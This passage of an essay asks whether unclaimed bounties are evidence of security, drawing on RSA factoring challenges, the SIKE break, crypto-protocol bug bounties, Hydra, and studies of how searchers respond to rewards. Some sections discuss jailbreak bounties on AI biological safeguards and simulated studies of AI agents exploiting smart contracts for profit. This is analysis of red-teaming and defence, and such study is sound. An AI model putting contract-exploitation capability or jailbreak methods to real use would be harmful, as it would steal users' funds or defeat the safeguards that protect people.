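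The prizes also had little relation to difficulty. The prize for RSA-2048 was only 2.7 times the prize for RSA-896, though factoring it would take about 35 billion times the work. Schechter had read the company's unclaimed prizes as a lower bound on the cost of factoring. The $200,000 prize for RSA-2048 is a correct lower bound but far too low to be useful, and customers could learn much more from key sizes than from prize amounts.

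An unclaimed factoring prize was also evidence only about factoring. Cook notes that it may be possible to break RSA without factoring. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit keys easier. One made the keys easier to factor, and the other made signatures easier to forge. RSA Security awarded its prizes for factors, so someone who could forge signatures without finding the factors would have had nothing to submit.

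### Money and prestige

The prizes covered only a small part of the cost of winning them. The main stage of factoring RSA-768 would have taken a single ordinary processor about 1,500 years, so the $50,000 prize would have come to about $33 per year of computing. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that RSA-250, which carried no prize, took roughly 2,700 years of processor-core time, spread across tens of thousands of machines.

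The costs of the recent records are clearer. Lu put the cost of factoring RSA-260 at about $414,000, for some 4,900 days of work by a graphics processor (GPU), according to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. RSA-896 took about 30 GPU-years, which at Lu's price per day would cost more than $900,000, twelve times the prize that RSA Security had withdrawn. Weis probably spent much less, because he used idle GPUs.

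Franke's group provided the best evidence on motive. In May 2005 it factored RSA-200, which had no prize, and in November it collected $20,000 for factoring RSA-640, which is seven digits shorter. A team that wanted the money would have factored the easier, paid number first, before a rival could. Another of RSA Security's contests provided similar evidence. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, won $10,000 for breaking a message encrypted with DES, then the US government's standard cipher. It had built a $250,000 machine to do so because it wanted to prove in public that DES was too weak to rely on.

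The searchers wanted to set a record or support an argument, and the prize mostly helped by giving everyone the same target. People will spend far more than the prize to break a target while it is famous, so if the prize is still unclaimed then, breaking the target probably costs well above the sum on offer. A target that would not set a record, like RSA-704 after 2009, can stay unbroken for years even though several teams could break it.

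Cognition and Anthropic had a further motive, since a factoring record is good advertising for the AI coding systems they both sell. Lu used Devin, Cognition's coding agent, to help move existing factoring software onto GPUs and tune it. He estimated that this cut the cost of the longest stage about tenfold. Weis used Claude for the same purpose, and the computation took ten days (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). Neither had a new algorithm. After six years without a record, three large RSA numbers were factored in about three months because the programming had become much easier.

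The same progress has made the smallest numbers on the list trivial to factor. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, which runs entirely on a GPU, factors the original 100-digit number in under a minute on one data-centre chip.

### SIKE and Poseidon

A graded list gives warning only if attackers improve gradually. In the case of SIKE they did not.

SIKE was an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the US agency NIST was considering it as a standard. In 2021 Microsoft, whose researchers had helped design it, offered $5,000 and $50,000 for breaking two scaled-down versions. Later that year Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto broke the smaller one by a known method, using a university's computing cluster for several days. This looked like the RSA challenge again, with the easiest version broken first, and with some effort.

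In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack based on a theorem from 1997. On a single processor core, their program broke the $5,000 version in about four minutes and the $50,000 version in about six. It then broke the smallest version proposed for real use in about an hour. The designers had expected that version to be out of everyone's reach, but breaking it took only about ten times as long as breaking the $50,000 version in Microsoft's challenge.

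Microsoft's prizes had measured how well people could carry out known attacks. The full scheme seemed safe because those attacks become hopelessly slow as the numbers grow, but the new attack slowed down far less. Before July 2022, there was no sign of it in the $50,000 reward, which had gone unclaimed for a year, or in the scheme's record of surviving more than a decade of study. The estimate for RSA-2048 also assumes that no one will find a much faster attack, although mathematicians have studied factoring for far longer.

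The Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, is running a similar graded challenge on Poseidon. Poseidon is a hash function, a program that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and it is popular in systems that prove a computation was done correctly without repeating it. It scrambles its input over many rounds. Since late 2024 the foundation has offered bounties for attacks on versions with fewer rounds, paying more for those it estimates to be harder. By early 2026 researchers had collected bounties on several of the small versions. Their attacks show how many rounds can be broken, which helps designers decide how many extra rounds to keep as a margin, but they do not break the full function.

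### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 an AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that researchers had believed for 27 years. Nobody had offered a reward for disproving it. But people believed it partly because many had tried to disprove it and nobody had succeeded, which is also why they trust a claim whose prize remains uncollected.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies positions for three of the switches, and a setting of all the switches satisfies the rule if at least one of those three is in its specified position. The puzzle is to find out whether any setting satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and every extra switch doubles the number, so trying them all takes 2ⁿ steps. Better methods exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured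 that the number of steps must still grow exponentially, with every method needing at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles for some constant c greater than zero.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that does escape. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives its running time, leaving out a factor that matters little, as

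2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √(log n), up to a constant, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The algorithm therefore beats 2^(cn) for any positive c once n is large enough. OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic published its own refutation, and *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) dates the core of that refutation to 16 October.

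Bill Gasarch, who writes the *Computational Complexity* blog with Fortnow, had drafted a post two years earlier on why people believed this conjecture and two others about the speed of algorithms. For each conjecture, the first reason he gave was that lots of people had worked on the problem without success. He added, "This is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting." By the time he published the draft as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), AI had refuted all three conjectures within a month. Fortnow had written on the blog, in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), that nobody could be completely confident of such assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

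That forecast held for ten years, and then an AI made the discovery. The long record of failure was good evidence of what human researchers could do with the ideas they had, but little evidence of what a different kind of searcher would find. However, OpenAI's models had solved under 10% of the problems they were given for an earlier release that October, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). One of their successes was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another well-known assumption about hard problems, so the researchers who had trusted it were right.

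The refutation has not made any real puzzle easier to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. One of the other two conjectures was that no algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, could do much better than n² steps for a list of n numbers. Anthropic's AI found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers the saving is under 2%, even before counting any extra work the new method needs per step.

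The attack on SIKE made a real system breakable in an hour. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, by contrast, could be refuted without making any practical problem faster to solve. Whether a break matters depends on what was claimed, because a claim about every possible input can fail for reasons no user would notice.

### Why AI systems are different

RSA-2048 has not changed since 2001, so evidence from failed attempts to factor it accumulates. AI developers, however, keep replacing their models and adjusting the safeguards. Neither of the models that OpenAI's reward now covers existed in July 2025. A year of failed attempts on one model is weak evidence about its successor, and an attack that failed may work a few months later.

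A number can't be patched, so after a factoring record the only remedy is for users to move to longer keys. A developer that learns of a jailbreak, however, will want to fix it, and the fix changes the system that searchers were attacking.

RSA Security could also add digits to make its problem harder by a roughly known amount. Nobody knows how to do this for jailbreaks. RSA-576 is a scaled-down RSA-2048, but a small model is not a scaled-down copy of a large one and may be easier or harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's test with ten questions was presumably harder to pass than its test with five, but there is no formula for how much harder. Without a graded family of problems, a developer gets no early warning from easier versions and cannot estimate from past breaks how much longer its safeguards are likely to last.

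A factorisation is also unusually easy to check, even by the standards of cryptography. Anthropic's researchers spent hundreds of hours validating and writing up an improved attack on the cipher AES that Claude had found, according to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, a LessWrong post. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo found the first version of OpenAI's refutation completely unreadable, and he and two colleagues wrote a clearer one before the company published it. In late November 2026, rumours spread that Anthropic had broken RSA. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'*, reported that the result was real but theoretical and unrelated to RSA. By then, 21 cryptographers had formed a panel to sort real breaks from false alarms.

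Mathematicians can eventually settle such questions, because a proof is either valid or not. With a jailbreak, somebody has to decide whether the text it produces is harmful enough to count, as in the dispute over Fable 5. Outsiders could judge for themselves if the evidence were published, as Weis published the factors of RSA-896. Those factors were harmless, but a working jailbreak and the biological instructions it extracted could do harm, so a developer has good reason to keep secret the evidence that would show whether its claim had failed.

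## Rewards tied to funds at risk: bounties on crypto protocols

The people behind a crypto protocol can rarely keep a failure secret, because anyone can see the stolen money leave. A protocol consists of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain. Smart contracts move money according to their code, without a person approving each payment. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), these contracts run exchanges and lending markets, hold billions of dollars in total, and often lose money instantly and irreversibly when someone exploits a flaw.

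### The balance as a prize

If a protocol holds $100 million, anyone who finds a way to take the money could gain up to $100 million, even if the developers offer no bounty. The code is usually public, so anyone can search it for flaws. The prize grows as users deposit money and shrinks as they withdraw it. Users may also trust a protocol more, and deposit more, the longer it goes unbroken. The prize would then grow over time, as Schechter's reward does, although nobody publishes a schedule or sets money aside.

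The money a protocol holds is a prize for anyone who can break it, but to most people that prize is worth less than the full balance. A thief risks prison and may have to return part of the money, and an honest searcher can't keep any of it. An untouched balance therefore shows mainly that nobody willing to steal found a way to do it. A bounty gives people who wouldn't steal a reason to look for flaws.

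### Paying a share of the funds

Immunefi, a platform that runs bounty programmes for crypto projects, proposed tying the size of a bounty to the funds at risk. Consensys Diligence's *Why Your Web3 Project Needs A Bug Bounty Program* (2023) gives the example of a flaw that endangers $200 million, for which the finder should earn $20 million. It also raises the objection that a hacker who could steal the whole sum has little reason to accept a tenth of it. The bounty's main advantage over theft is that the finder can spend the money legally.

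Immunefi gives a badge to projects that meet its standard. Under Immunefi's rules, a project that scales its rewards for critical flaws must pay at least 10% of the funds at risk, up to a maximum the project chooses. The minimum reward must be $50,000 or 25% of the maximum, whichever is lower. Neither requirement applies to a project that offers one flat sum for any critical flaw.

One programme on Immunefi's site pays 10% of the funds directly affected, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $1 million.

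| Funds affected | Reward | Share of the funds |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| $500,000 | $50,000 | 10% |
| $5 million | $500,000 | 10% |
| $10 million | $1 million | 10% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% |

Once a protocol holds more than $10 million, the bounty shrinks relative to what a thief could steal as the holdings grow. Another programme on Immunefi's site reaches its maximum of $50,000 when only $500,000 is at risk. The Ethereum Foundation pays at most $1 million for a flaw in Ethereum itself, however much money depends on the network.

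The programme in the table values the funds on the day the report arrives, so a searcher who expects deposits to grow may gain by waiting, as under a rising reward. Immunefi gives this incentive to wait as the reason for the minimum reward. Someone who finds a flaw in a contract holding $100,000 would have to wait for the deposits to grow more than fivefold before the reward rose above the minimum. The reward stops rising once the funds reach $10 million.

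The largest payment went to a researcher who reported a flaw in Wormhole, a protocol for moving money between blockchains. Wormhole paid its maximum of $10 million, about 1.4% of the $736 million at risk, according to the blog Vibe Agent Making. The highest maximum now on offer, according to the same blog, is $16 million from a protocol called Usual. Such sums are rare, and Immunefi puts the average payment for a critical flaw at $114,355 and the median at $20,000, which is less than the $50,000 minimum in the table.

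### Payouts and thefts in 2025 and 2026

Payments and thefts both rose sharply in 2026. Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026) compares the first eleven months of each year, using figures from Immunefi and the data service DefiLlama.

| | January to November 2025 | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties for critical flaws | $6.1 million | $13.7 million |
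| Researchers who earned one | 107 | 207 |
| Money stolen across the industry | $2.69 billion | $8.84 billion |
| Number of thefts | 134 | 377 |
| Median theft | $811,000 | about $400,000 |

Immunefi's researchers earned about $13.45 million for 837 valid reports in the first half of 2026, including reports of less serious flaws, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026*. By July, they had earned a total of $143.1 million since the platform began.

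Most of the stolen money, about $7.3 billion, was lost through stolen keys and infrastructure failures, including more than $6.3 billion in a single incident at the exchange Binance in October. Flaws in smart contracts caused roughly half of the thefts but only 5% of the losses, or about $440 million. That is still about 32 times what researchers earned for reporting critical flaws.

The published totals also disagree. Basis Desk puts losses for November 2026 at $107.1 million. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) cites a figure of $268.2 million from the security firm CertiK, most of it from wallet breaches. Anyone can look up a balance, but deciding which losses count as hacks still requires human judgment.

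### How long a bounty goes unclaimed

Most crypto bounties that run for several years pay for a critical flaw. Immunefi examined 593 programmes between January 2021 and February 2026. Of those at least one year old, 61.4% had paid for one. The share was 73.9% for those at least two years old, 87.2% at three years, 92.9% at four and 93.9% at five.

Immunefi, which sells these programmes, concludes that the rest have not run for long enough. The figures don't quite show that, because developers keep changing their code, and a flaw that earns a bounty in the fifth year may be in code written the month before. In 129 programmes, researchers found critical flaws in at least two calendar years. Either way, a first year without a successful claim is weak evidence that a protocol can be trusted, because many programmes have one and pay for a critical flaw later.

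A clean audit is also weak evidence that code is secure. In The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026), Immunefi reports that the median of 1,178 audits by leading firms found no serious bugs. The audits found an average of 1.5 serious bugs each, compared with 6.2 in 58 of Immunefi's own competitions, where many researchers examine one codebase for a share of a prize. Projects that hold competitions may have newer or worse code, so the comparison may be unfair to the auditors.

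In the same analysis, finding a critical bug cost $6,548 in a competition and about $66,000 in an audit. By Schechter's reasoning, the competition figure is a rough upper bound on the cost of breaking the code that had those bugs, since researchers were willing to hand them over for that much. A contract with such a bug could later hold millions of dollars.

### Hydra

In *Enter the Hydra*, Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues (2018) tried to make a small bounty more attractive than a large theft by changing the program as well as the reward.

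Several programmers write the same smart contract independently, preferably in different programming languages. Each version is a "head" of the Hydra. A coordinating contract holds the money, passes every request to all the heads and compares their outputs. It carries out the request only if the outputs match. Otherwise, it cancels the request, pays the bounty to whoever sent it, and shuts down so that users can get their money back. The searcher does not have to trust the developers to pay, because the bounty is already in escrow.

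A flaw in one head is therefore worth only the bounty. To steal the balance, an attacker needs an input that makes every head give the same wrong answer. Breidenbach and colleagues measured how much rarer such inputs are with a ratio they called the exploit gap:

gap = P(an input exploits at least one head) / P(an input exploits the whole Hydra)

Suppose an attacker has found a flaw in one head. She can claim the bounty now, or keep it secret and look for a flaw that affects all the heads. If an honest searcher reports any flaw in the meantime, the contract shuts down and she gets nothing. Let α be the rate at which all honest searchers together find flaws, divided by the attacker's own rate. Her chance of finding a complete exploit first is 1/(α × gap + 1), so she does better to claim the bounty when

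bounty > balance / (α × gap + 1)

Breidenbach and colleagues estimated the gap from an earlier NASA experiment in which programmers wrote several versions of the same software. The gap was only about 5 on some tests when a majority of three versions decided the answer, but it averaged 4,400 when all three had to agree, as in Hydra. If the attacker works as fast as all the honest searchers combined (α = 1), a contract holding $100 million would need a bounty of $16.7 million with a gap of 5, but about $22,700 with a gap of 4,400.

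Hydra also avoids a weakness of Ozment's bug auction, where a searcher can often withhold a flaw with little risk because a report of a different flaw only resets the reward. With Hydra, a report of any flaw in any head ends the contest, so waiting is much riskier.

#### Where the assumptions fail

Hydra's heads may share a flaw. Earlier experiments showed that programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. Hydra can tolerate some overlap, but if all the heads give the same wrong answer, it detects no disagreement and pays no bounty. Anyone who finds such a flaw gains more by stealing the balance, unless another bounty pays more than the balance is worth.

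Breidenbach and colleagues reviewed nine past smart contract failures and judged that Hydra would probably have prevented six. They thought it would have helped only partly with the two largest, both at Parity, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets. Those two affected $480 million of the roughly $630 million at stake across all nine. In a more encouraging trial, three of the researchers each wrote a version of two simple contracts. They found several bugs in every version, but none that affected all three.

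The formula also assumes that a searcher can claim the bounty instantly, but on a blockchain others can see a claim before it takes effect. An attacker withholding a flaw can watch for someone else's claim and pay to have her own processed first. She then loses nothing by waiting, so the bounty again has to exceed the balance to persuade her to report. Breidenbach and colleagues proposed disguising claims as ordinary payments and requiring a deposit with each one. The attacker would have to keep making deposits because she could not see when a rival was about to claim. In their example, with a $100,000 bounty and a week of competition, a deposit of $278 is enough to make this unprofitable.

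Nobody knows α in advance, and it probably depends on the size of the bounty, since $22,700 may attract few honest searchers. If the attacker worked a hundred times as fast as all the honest searchers together, the required bounty would rise to $2.2 million, even with a gap of 4,400.

Users must also tolerate a sudden shutdown, and they pay more for each transaction. *SMACS* (2020), which describes a way to run the heads outside the blockchain, estimates that each extra head in a Hydra adds roughly one contract's worth of computing. Breidenbach and colleagues measured a somewhat smaller increase.

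Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues put one Hydra contract on the live Ethereum network with a $3,000 bounty, which they planned to raise as the contract passed further reviews. The bounty was still $3,000 when they described the project again in *The Hydra Framework for Principled, Automated Bug Bounties*. They had yet to measure how independently real contracts fail, and they acknowledged that attackers do not always choose the most profitable option.

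### The Balancer theft

On 3 November 2025, attackers stole more than $100 million from the second version of Balancer, a protocol for trading cryptocurrencies, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Trail of Bits, a security firm, had audited that version in 2021. Other estimates are higher. AMBCrypto put the theft at $128 million and reported that the total held in Balancer then fell from $443 million to $186 million. It also reported that rescuers had recovered $33 million.

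Balancer had taken more precautions than most protocols. *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack*, by the security company Certora, describes the company's four years of work with Balancer's developers. Every version had active bug bounties and had been through several audits and formal verification (mathematical proof that code has certain properties). A reward of 10% of what the attackers took would have been more than $10 million, at least as much as Wormhole paid. With a maximum of $1 million, as in Immunefi's example, the reward would have been less than 1% of what they took.

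The attackers almost certainly spent a tiny fraction of $100 million to break Balancer. Schechter's reasoning, applied the day before the theft, would have put the cost above $100 million, because more than that was available and nobody had taken it. The reasoning fails because searchers don't know whether a flaw exists. They weigh the cost of searching against the prize multiplied by their chance of winning it. After four years of audits that chance looked small, so even a huge prize may have attracted few serious searchers.

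Balancer's record was also shorter than it looked. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the auditing firm OpenZeppelin, wrote that the firm had audited Balancer's second version before Balancer's developers introduced the weakness. Anyone who counted those audits in Balancer's favour was relying on checks of earlier code.

### What AI agents can earn

AI agents have made it much cheaper to search for flaws in smart contracts. In a project for Anthropic's fellows programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much money agents could take by exploiting these flaws. They used simulated copies of blockchains, so nobody lost money.

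Their first test used 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of them, for $550.1 million in simulated money. Because the models might have read about some of these thefts during training, the researchers separately examined the thefts after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of those contracts, just over half, for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of this sum. On the 2025 thefts, the amount the best models took had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year.

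The amount an exploit earned depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and did not correlate meaningfully with the code's complexity or with how long the contract had survived before the real theft. These results cover only contracts that someone had already broken, but they give no reason to think that a contract is harder to break because it holds more money.

In October 2025 the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth a total of $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw.

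Other people soon found both flaws. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by one flaw while the researchers were still arranging to do so. A thief used the other to take about $1,000 four days after the AI agent discovered it. Two cases are weak evidence, but repeat discoveries were much rarer among the Microsoft flaws that Ozment counted. If many searchers now run similar models on the same code, holding back a flaw may be much riskier than it was in 2004, which would make a rising reward work better.

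Newer models earn more in simulated attacks. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), a test on 200 real flaws, GPT-5.5 made a simulated profit of $57.4 million and Claude Opus 4.7 made $45.5 million. DeepSeek V4 made $44.7 million at an average cost of 37 cents per case, or about $74 for the whole set. These costs are lower than a real attacker's would be, because every contract in the set was known to have a flaw and a real attacker would also have to pay for searches that found nothing. Such searches made up most of the cost in October 2025.

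A contract holding $5,000 used to be safe from most experts because it was not worth a day of their time. If an agent can now search it for flaws for about a dollar, someone has probably run that search, so an untouched small balance is better evidence of security than it used to be. But years of survival before such agents existed are weak evidence of how a contract will do against them.

The thefts of 2026 fit this picture. Their number nearly tripled while the median amount stolen halved, as one would expect if attackers had started going after smaller targets, although these figures also include thefts of keys. Honest searchers are also finding more flaws. Immunefi confirmed 37 critical flaws in November 2026, up from six a year earlier. Basis Desk reports that Immunefi's head of security, Gonçalo Magalhães, attributed the faster pace largely to AI.

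### Harm without a price

AI safeguards usually don't protect money. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets only text, unless the system controls funds, as Freysa did. For most people who could break OpenAI's biological safeguards, the $50,000 reward is probably the only money they could make from it. Balancer's attackers, by contrast, had more than $100 million to gain whether or not anyone offered a bounty.

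A jailbreak is also much harder to notice than a theft. Anyone can see a protocol's balance fall when someone robs it, but a model whose safeguards have failed goes on working as before. The developer may find traces in its usage records, but outsiders cannot tell whether somebody has found a jailbreak and is using it quietly.

Hydra's automatic judge would not help, because it depends on every version giving exactly the same answer. Two chatbots can correctly refuse the same request in different words.

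An AI developer also can't set its bounty at 10% of what is at risk. A crypto protocol's developers can do this because they can look up how much their users stand to lose, but there is no comparable figure to look up for the expected harm from a model that gives out dangerous biological instructions. Most of that harm would fall on people who had never used the model.

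## Who searches, and how pay changes the search

A bounty produces evidence only through the effort people put into winning it. If nobody looks for flaws, a reward of $1 million will stay unclaimed just as a reward of $100 would. Issuers often don't know how much people searched, because they hear only from those who think they have found a flaw.

### Google's pay rise

Google provides the most detailed evidence of what happens when an issuer pays more. The rewards in its main bug bounty programme had barely changed since 2013 when it raised them in July 2024. The maximum for its most sensitive products, which it calls Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the least important products stayed the same.

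Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the rise with the six months after it. All were affiliated with Google Research and could use non-public records. They counted confirmed flaws rather than reports, since most reports lead to nothing. After merging duplicates, they had 957 flaws from 487 people. For comparison, they used two smaller Google programmes whose published rewards had not changed.

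They looked for a change in several ways. The simplest was to compare the average number of flaws per month before and after July 2024. They also fitted one straight line to the months before the rise and another to the months after. The jump between the lines at July 2024 estimates the immediate effect (a regression discontinuity design), and the change in slope estimates a gradual one (a regression kink design). A gradual effect is plausible because a flaw can take months to find.

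Finally, they calculated elasticities by dividing the percentage change in the number of flaws by the percentage change in the average payment per flaw.

| Flaws counted | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, in the programme that raised its rewards | about 37 | about 50 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Tier 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.2 (2.2 to 32.4) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 (0.7 to 9.0) |
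| All, in the comparison programmes | 14.9 | 16.5 | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

The overall increase of about 13 flaws a month was statistically significant. The jump and the change in slope also suggested an increase but were less certain, with p-values between 0.09 and 0.10. The change in quality was much clearer. People found about six Tier 0 flaws in the 18 months before pay rose and about 20 in the six months after.

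The elasticities are rough because the average payment depends partly on which flaws people report, as shown by its 76% rise even in the comparison programmes. If the Tier 0 elasticity were calculated from the increase in the published maximum instead of the average payment, it would be about 4.

Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, which may itself have attracted searchers. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud flaws from the analysis, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 flaws and high-quality reports remained. There is therefore stronger evidence that higher pay brought better finds than that it brought more of them.

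Google received one Tier 0 flaw every three months before it roughly tripled the maximum reward, and more than three a month afterward. Low pay was probably part of the reason for the earlier low rate, which could have misled an outsider into thinking that few flaws were left. Some of the flaws found after the increase may have been new, since Google keeps changing its software and Wang and colleagues had no data on how many flaws existed.

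#### Who did the extra work

The number of newcomers did not clearly increase, and most newcomers never find a real flaw. The difference came from a small group of them who were unusually productive in their first six months. Veterans (anyone who had taken part before the pay rise) found fewer flaws overall but more of the valuable ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of searcher. Incidental searchers come across a flaw while using a product and report it if the reward is worth the trouble of writing it up. Professionals treat searching as a major source of income, so they respond more to pay. On this account, a higher reward may attract few extra people but make the search much more capable.

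Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes. If so, Google's pay rise made unclaimed rewards elsewhere slightly weaker evidence, because fewer good searchers were trying to earn them. Google also raised its rewards in one large step, so these data cannot show how searchers would respond to a reward that grows by a dollar a day, which gives nobody a reason to start searching on any particular day.

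### When searching is worth the cost

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) models the decision to search. Each person knows what they would give up to search, including other work and the time needed to learn the software. A person who searches finds an existing flaw with probability q. If several people find it, one chosen at random gets the reward.

People search only if the reward, multiplied by their chance of winning it, exceeds their cost. Each extra searcher reduces everyone else's chance, which limits how many take part. In a very large public crowd, only people whose costs are close to the lowest possible will search, and their expected number settles at a figure κ. The chance that somebody finds an existing flaw is then

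P(found) = 1 − e^(−qκ)

where e^(−qκ) is the chance that everyone misses it. If q is one half, the chance of discovery is 63% with two expected searchers and 95% with six. It stays below 100% however large the crowd, because people stop joining once their expected pay no longer covers their cost.

When there is only one possible flaw, κ is the solution to

κ = vμ(1 − e^(−qκ)) / c

where v is the reward, μ is the probability that the flaw exists and c is the lowest cost of searching. The top of the fraction is the amount that searchers as a group can expect to win. Dividing it by the cost of one search gives the number of searches that this amount will pay for.

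One of the paper's numerical examples, read in thousands of dollars, has a lowest cost of $1,000 and a budget of $5,000. The flaw has a 50% chance of existing, and each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. If the issuer offers the whole $5,000 as the reward, the formula gives an expected 0.93 searchers and a 37% chance of discovering the flaw if it exists.

In this example, nobody searches unless the reward is above c/(μq), which is $4,000. If a reward started at $100 and climbed, the time it spent below $4,000 would be no evidence of security. If people came to believe the chance of a flaw was only one in ten, the reward would have to exceed $20,000 to attract anyone. This is an argument for raising the reward as confidence in a safety claim grows, although the model has a fixed reward and leaves out people who would search for pleasure.

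### Planting a bug on purpose

Gersbach and colleagues propose that the issuer insert an artificial bug and offer a reward for finding it too. Finding it is worth nothing to the issuer, but searchers know it is there, so they have a better chance of earning something and more of them take part. While looking for it, they may find a real flaw.

Suppose the issuer in the example values the discovery of a real flaw at $10,000. By spending part of the $5,000 on an easy artificial bug, it can raise the expected number of searchers from 0.93 to 1.83, the number that leaves it best off after paying them. The chance of finding a real flaw then rises from 37% to 60%.

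One artificial bug is enough, because money spent on such bugs attracts the most people when it all goes to the easiest one to find. An artificial bug helps most when the issuer places a high value on finding real flaws, when real flaws are likely or when the budget is small. An issuer confident in its safety claim would think real flaws unlikely, so it would see less reason to include one.

Searchers also have to believe that the issuer planted the bug. A notary could confirm this, or the issuer could publish a cryptographic commitment, a piece of data that binds the issuer to the altered code without revealing it. Everyone could then check the code against the commitment when the search ends. A zero-knowledge proof would convince searchers at the start that a bug exists without showing them where it is, but such proofs are still difficult to produce for practical software.

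Artificial bugs may be most useful to an observer as a way to measure effort. Gersbach and colleagues suggest using them to find out how many people are active and how far they have probed the system. If nobody reports an easy artificial bug, probably few people have searched, so the lack of other reports is little evidence that the system has no real bugs.

They describe this use only briefly and do not test it. For it to work, the issuer must know how hard the artificial bug is to find. That is easier to judge in ordinary code than for jailbreaks, which have no scale of difficulty. Searchers who specialise in another kind of flaw might also work hard and miss the bug.

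### Why searchers move on

New bounty programmes draw people away from existing ones. In the HackerOne data that Maillart and colleagues studied, each extra programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Higher rewards at the new programmes also seemed to attract people, but the evidence for this was weak. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, older programmes lost fewer reports than younger ones, perhaps because they were receiving fewer to begin with.

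Moving to another programme makes financial sense for searchers. The total earnings of a searcher who finds k flaws in one programme grow roughly as k^1.40, but the frequency of searchers reaching k flaws falls as k^−1.85. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it falls as k^−0.45, and by the tenth flaw it is just over a third of what it was at the first. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff grows as k^0.19, and by the tenth flaw it is about 1.5 times what it was at the first.

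Maillart and colleagues think the reason is that each person brings particular skills and habits of thought. Once someone has found the flaws in a product that these help them see, they have little more to find there, though someone else may. In their data, twice as many searchers found about 2.1 times as many flaws. They therefore advise issuers to focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well.

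This is a problem for a rising reward, which depends on people searching late, when the sum is largest and the issuer most wants to advertise it. People find fewer flaws after a programme's first weeks, partly because fewer remain and partly because some searchers have left. An outsider who sees a large unclaimed reward cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

Resets add to the problem because they slow the growth of total earnings, even though the next flaw is usually harder to find. To keep a searcher's expected payoff steady within one programme, total earnings would have to grow roughly as k^1.85, faster than they did at the companies in the study.

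In some programmes, finds do not drop soon after launch. Twitter's stayed almost constant, and those of the social network VKontakte peaked months after its programme began. Google attracted skilled newcomers to a programme more than a decade old by raising its rewards. Ozment also considered sudden jumps in the reward as a way to attract searchers early. He cited research showing that one extra bidder can be worth more to an auctioneer than fine adjustments to prices and fees. He wanted issuers to give finders public credit so that they would earn a reputation as well as money.

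### How many people a prize attracts

In *AI Safety Bounties*, written for Rethink Priorities between January and June 2023, Patrick Levermore made a rough estimate that bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 of prize money. He divided a year's payments on HackerOne by the number of registered accounts. In 2021, for example, he put payments at about $57 million and accounts at one million, or $57 per account. He estimated the payments from running totals that HackerOne had published.

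People can open an account without searching for anything. Levermore also reports that less than 1% of HackerOne's accounts had ever earned a cash prize. If so, fewer than 10,000 accounts shared the $57 million, an average of more than $5,700 each. OpenAI's $50,000 reward would correspond to 1,000 people at $50 per participant, but to fewer than nine people capable of earning anything at $5,700 each.

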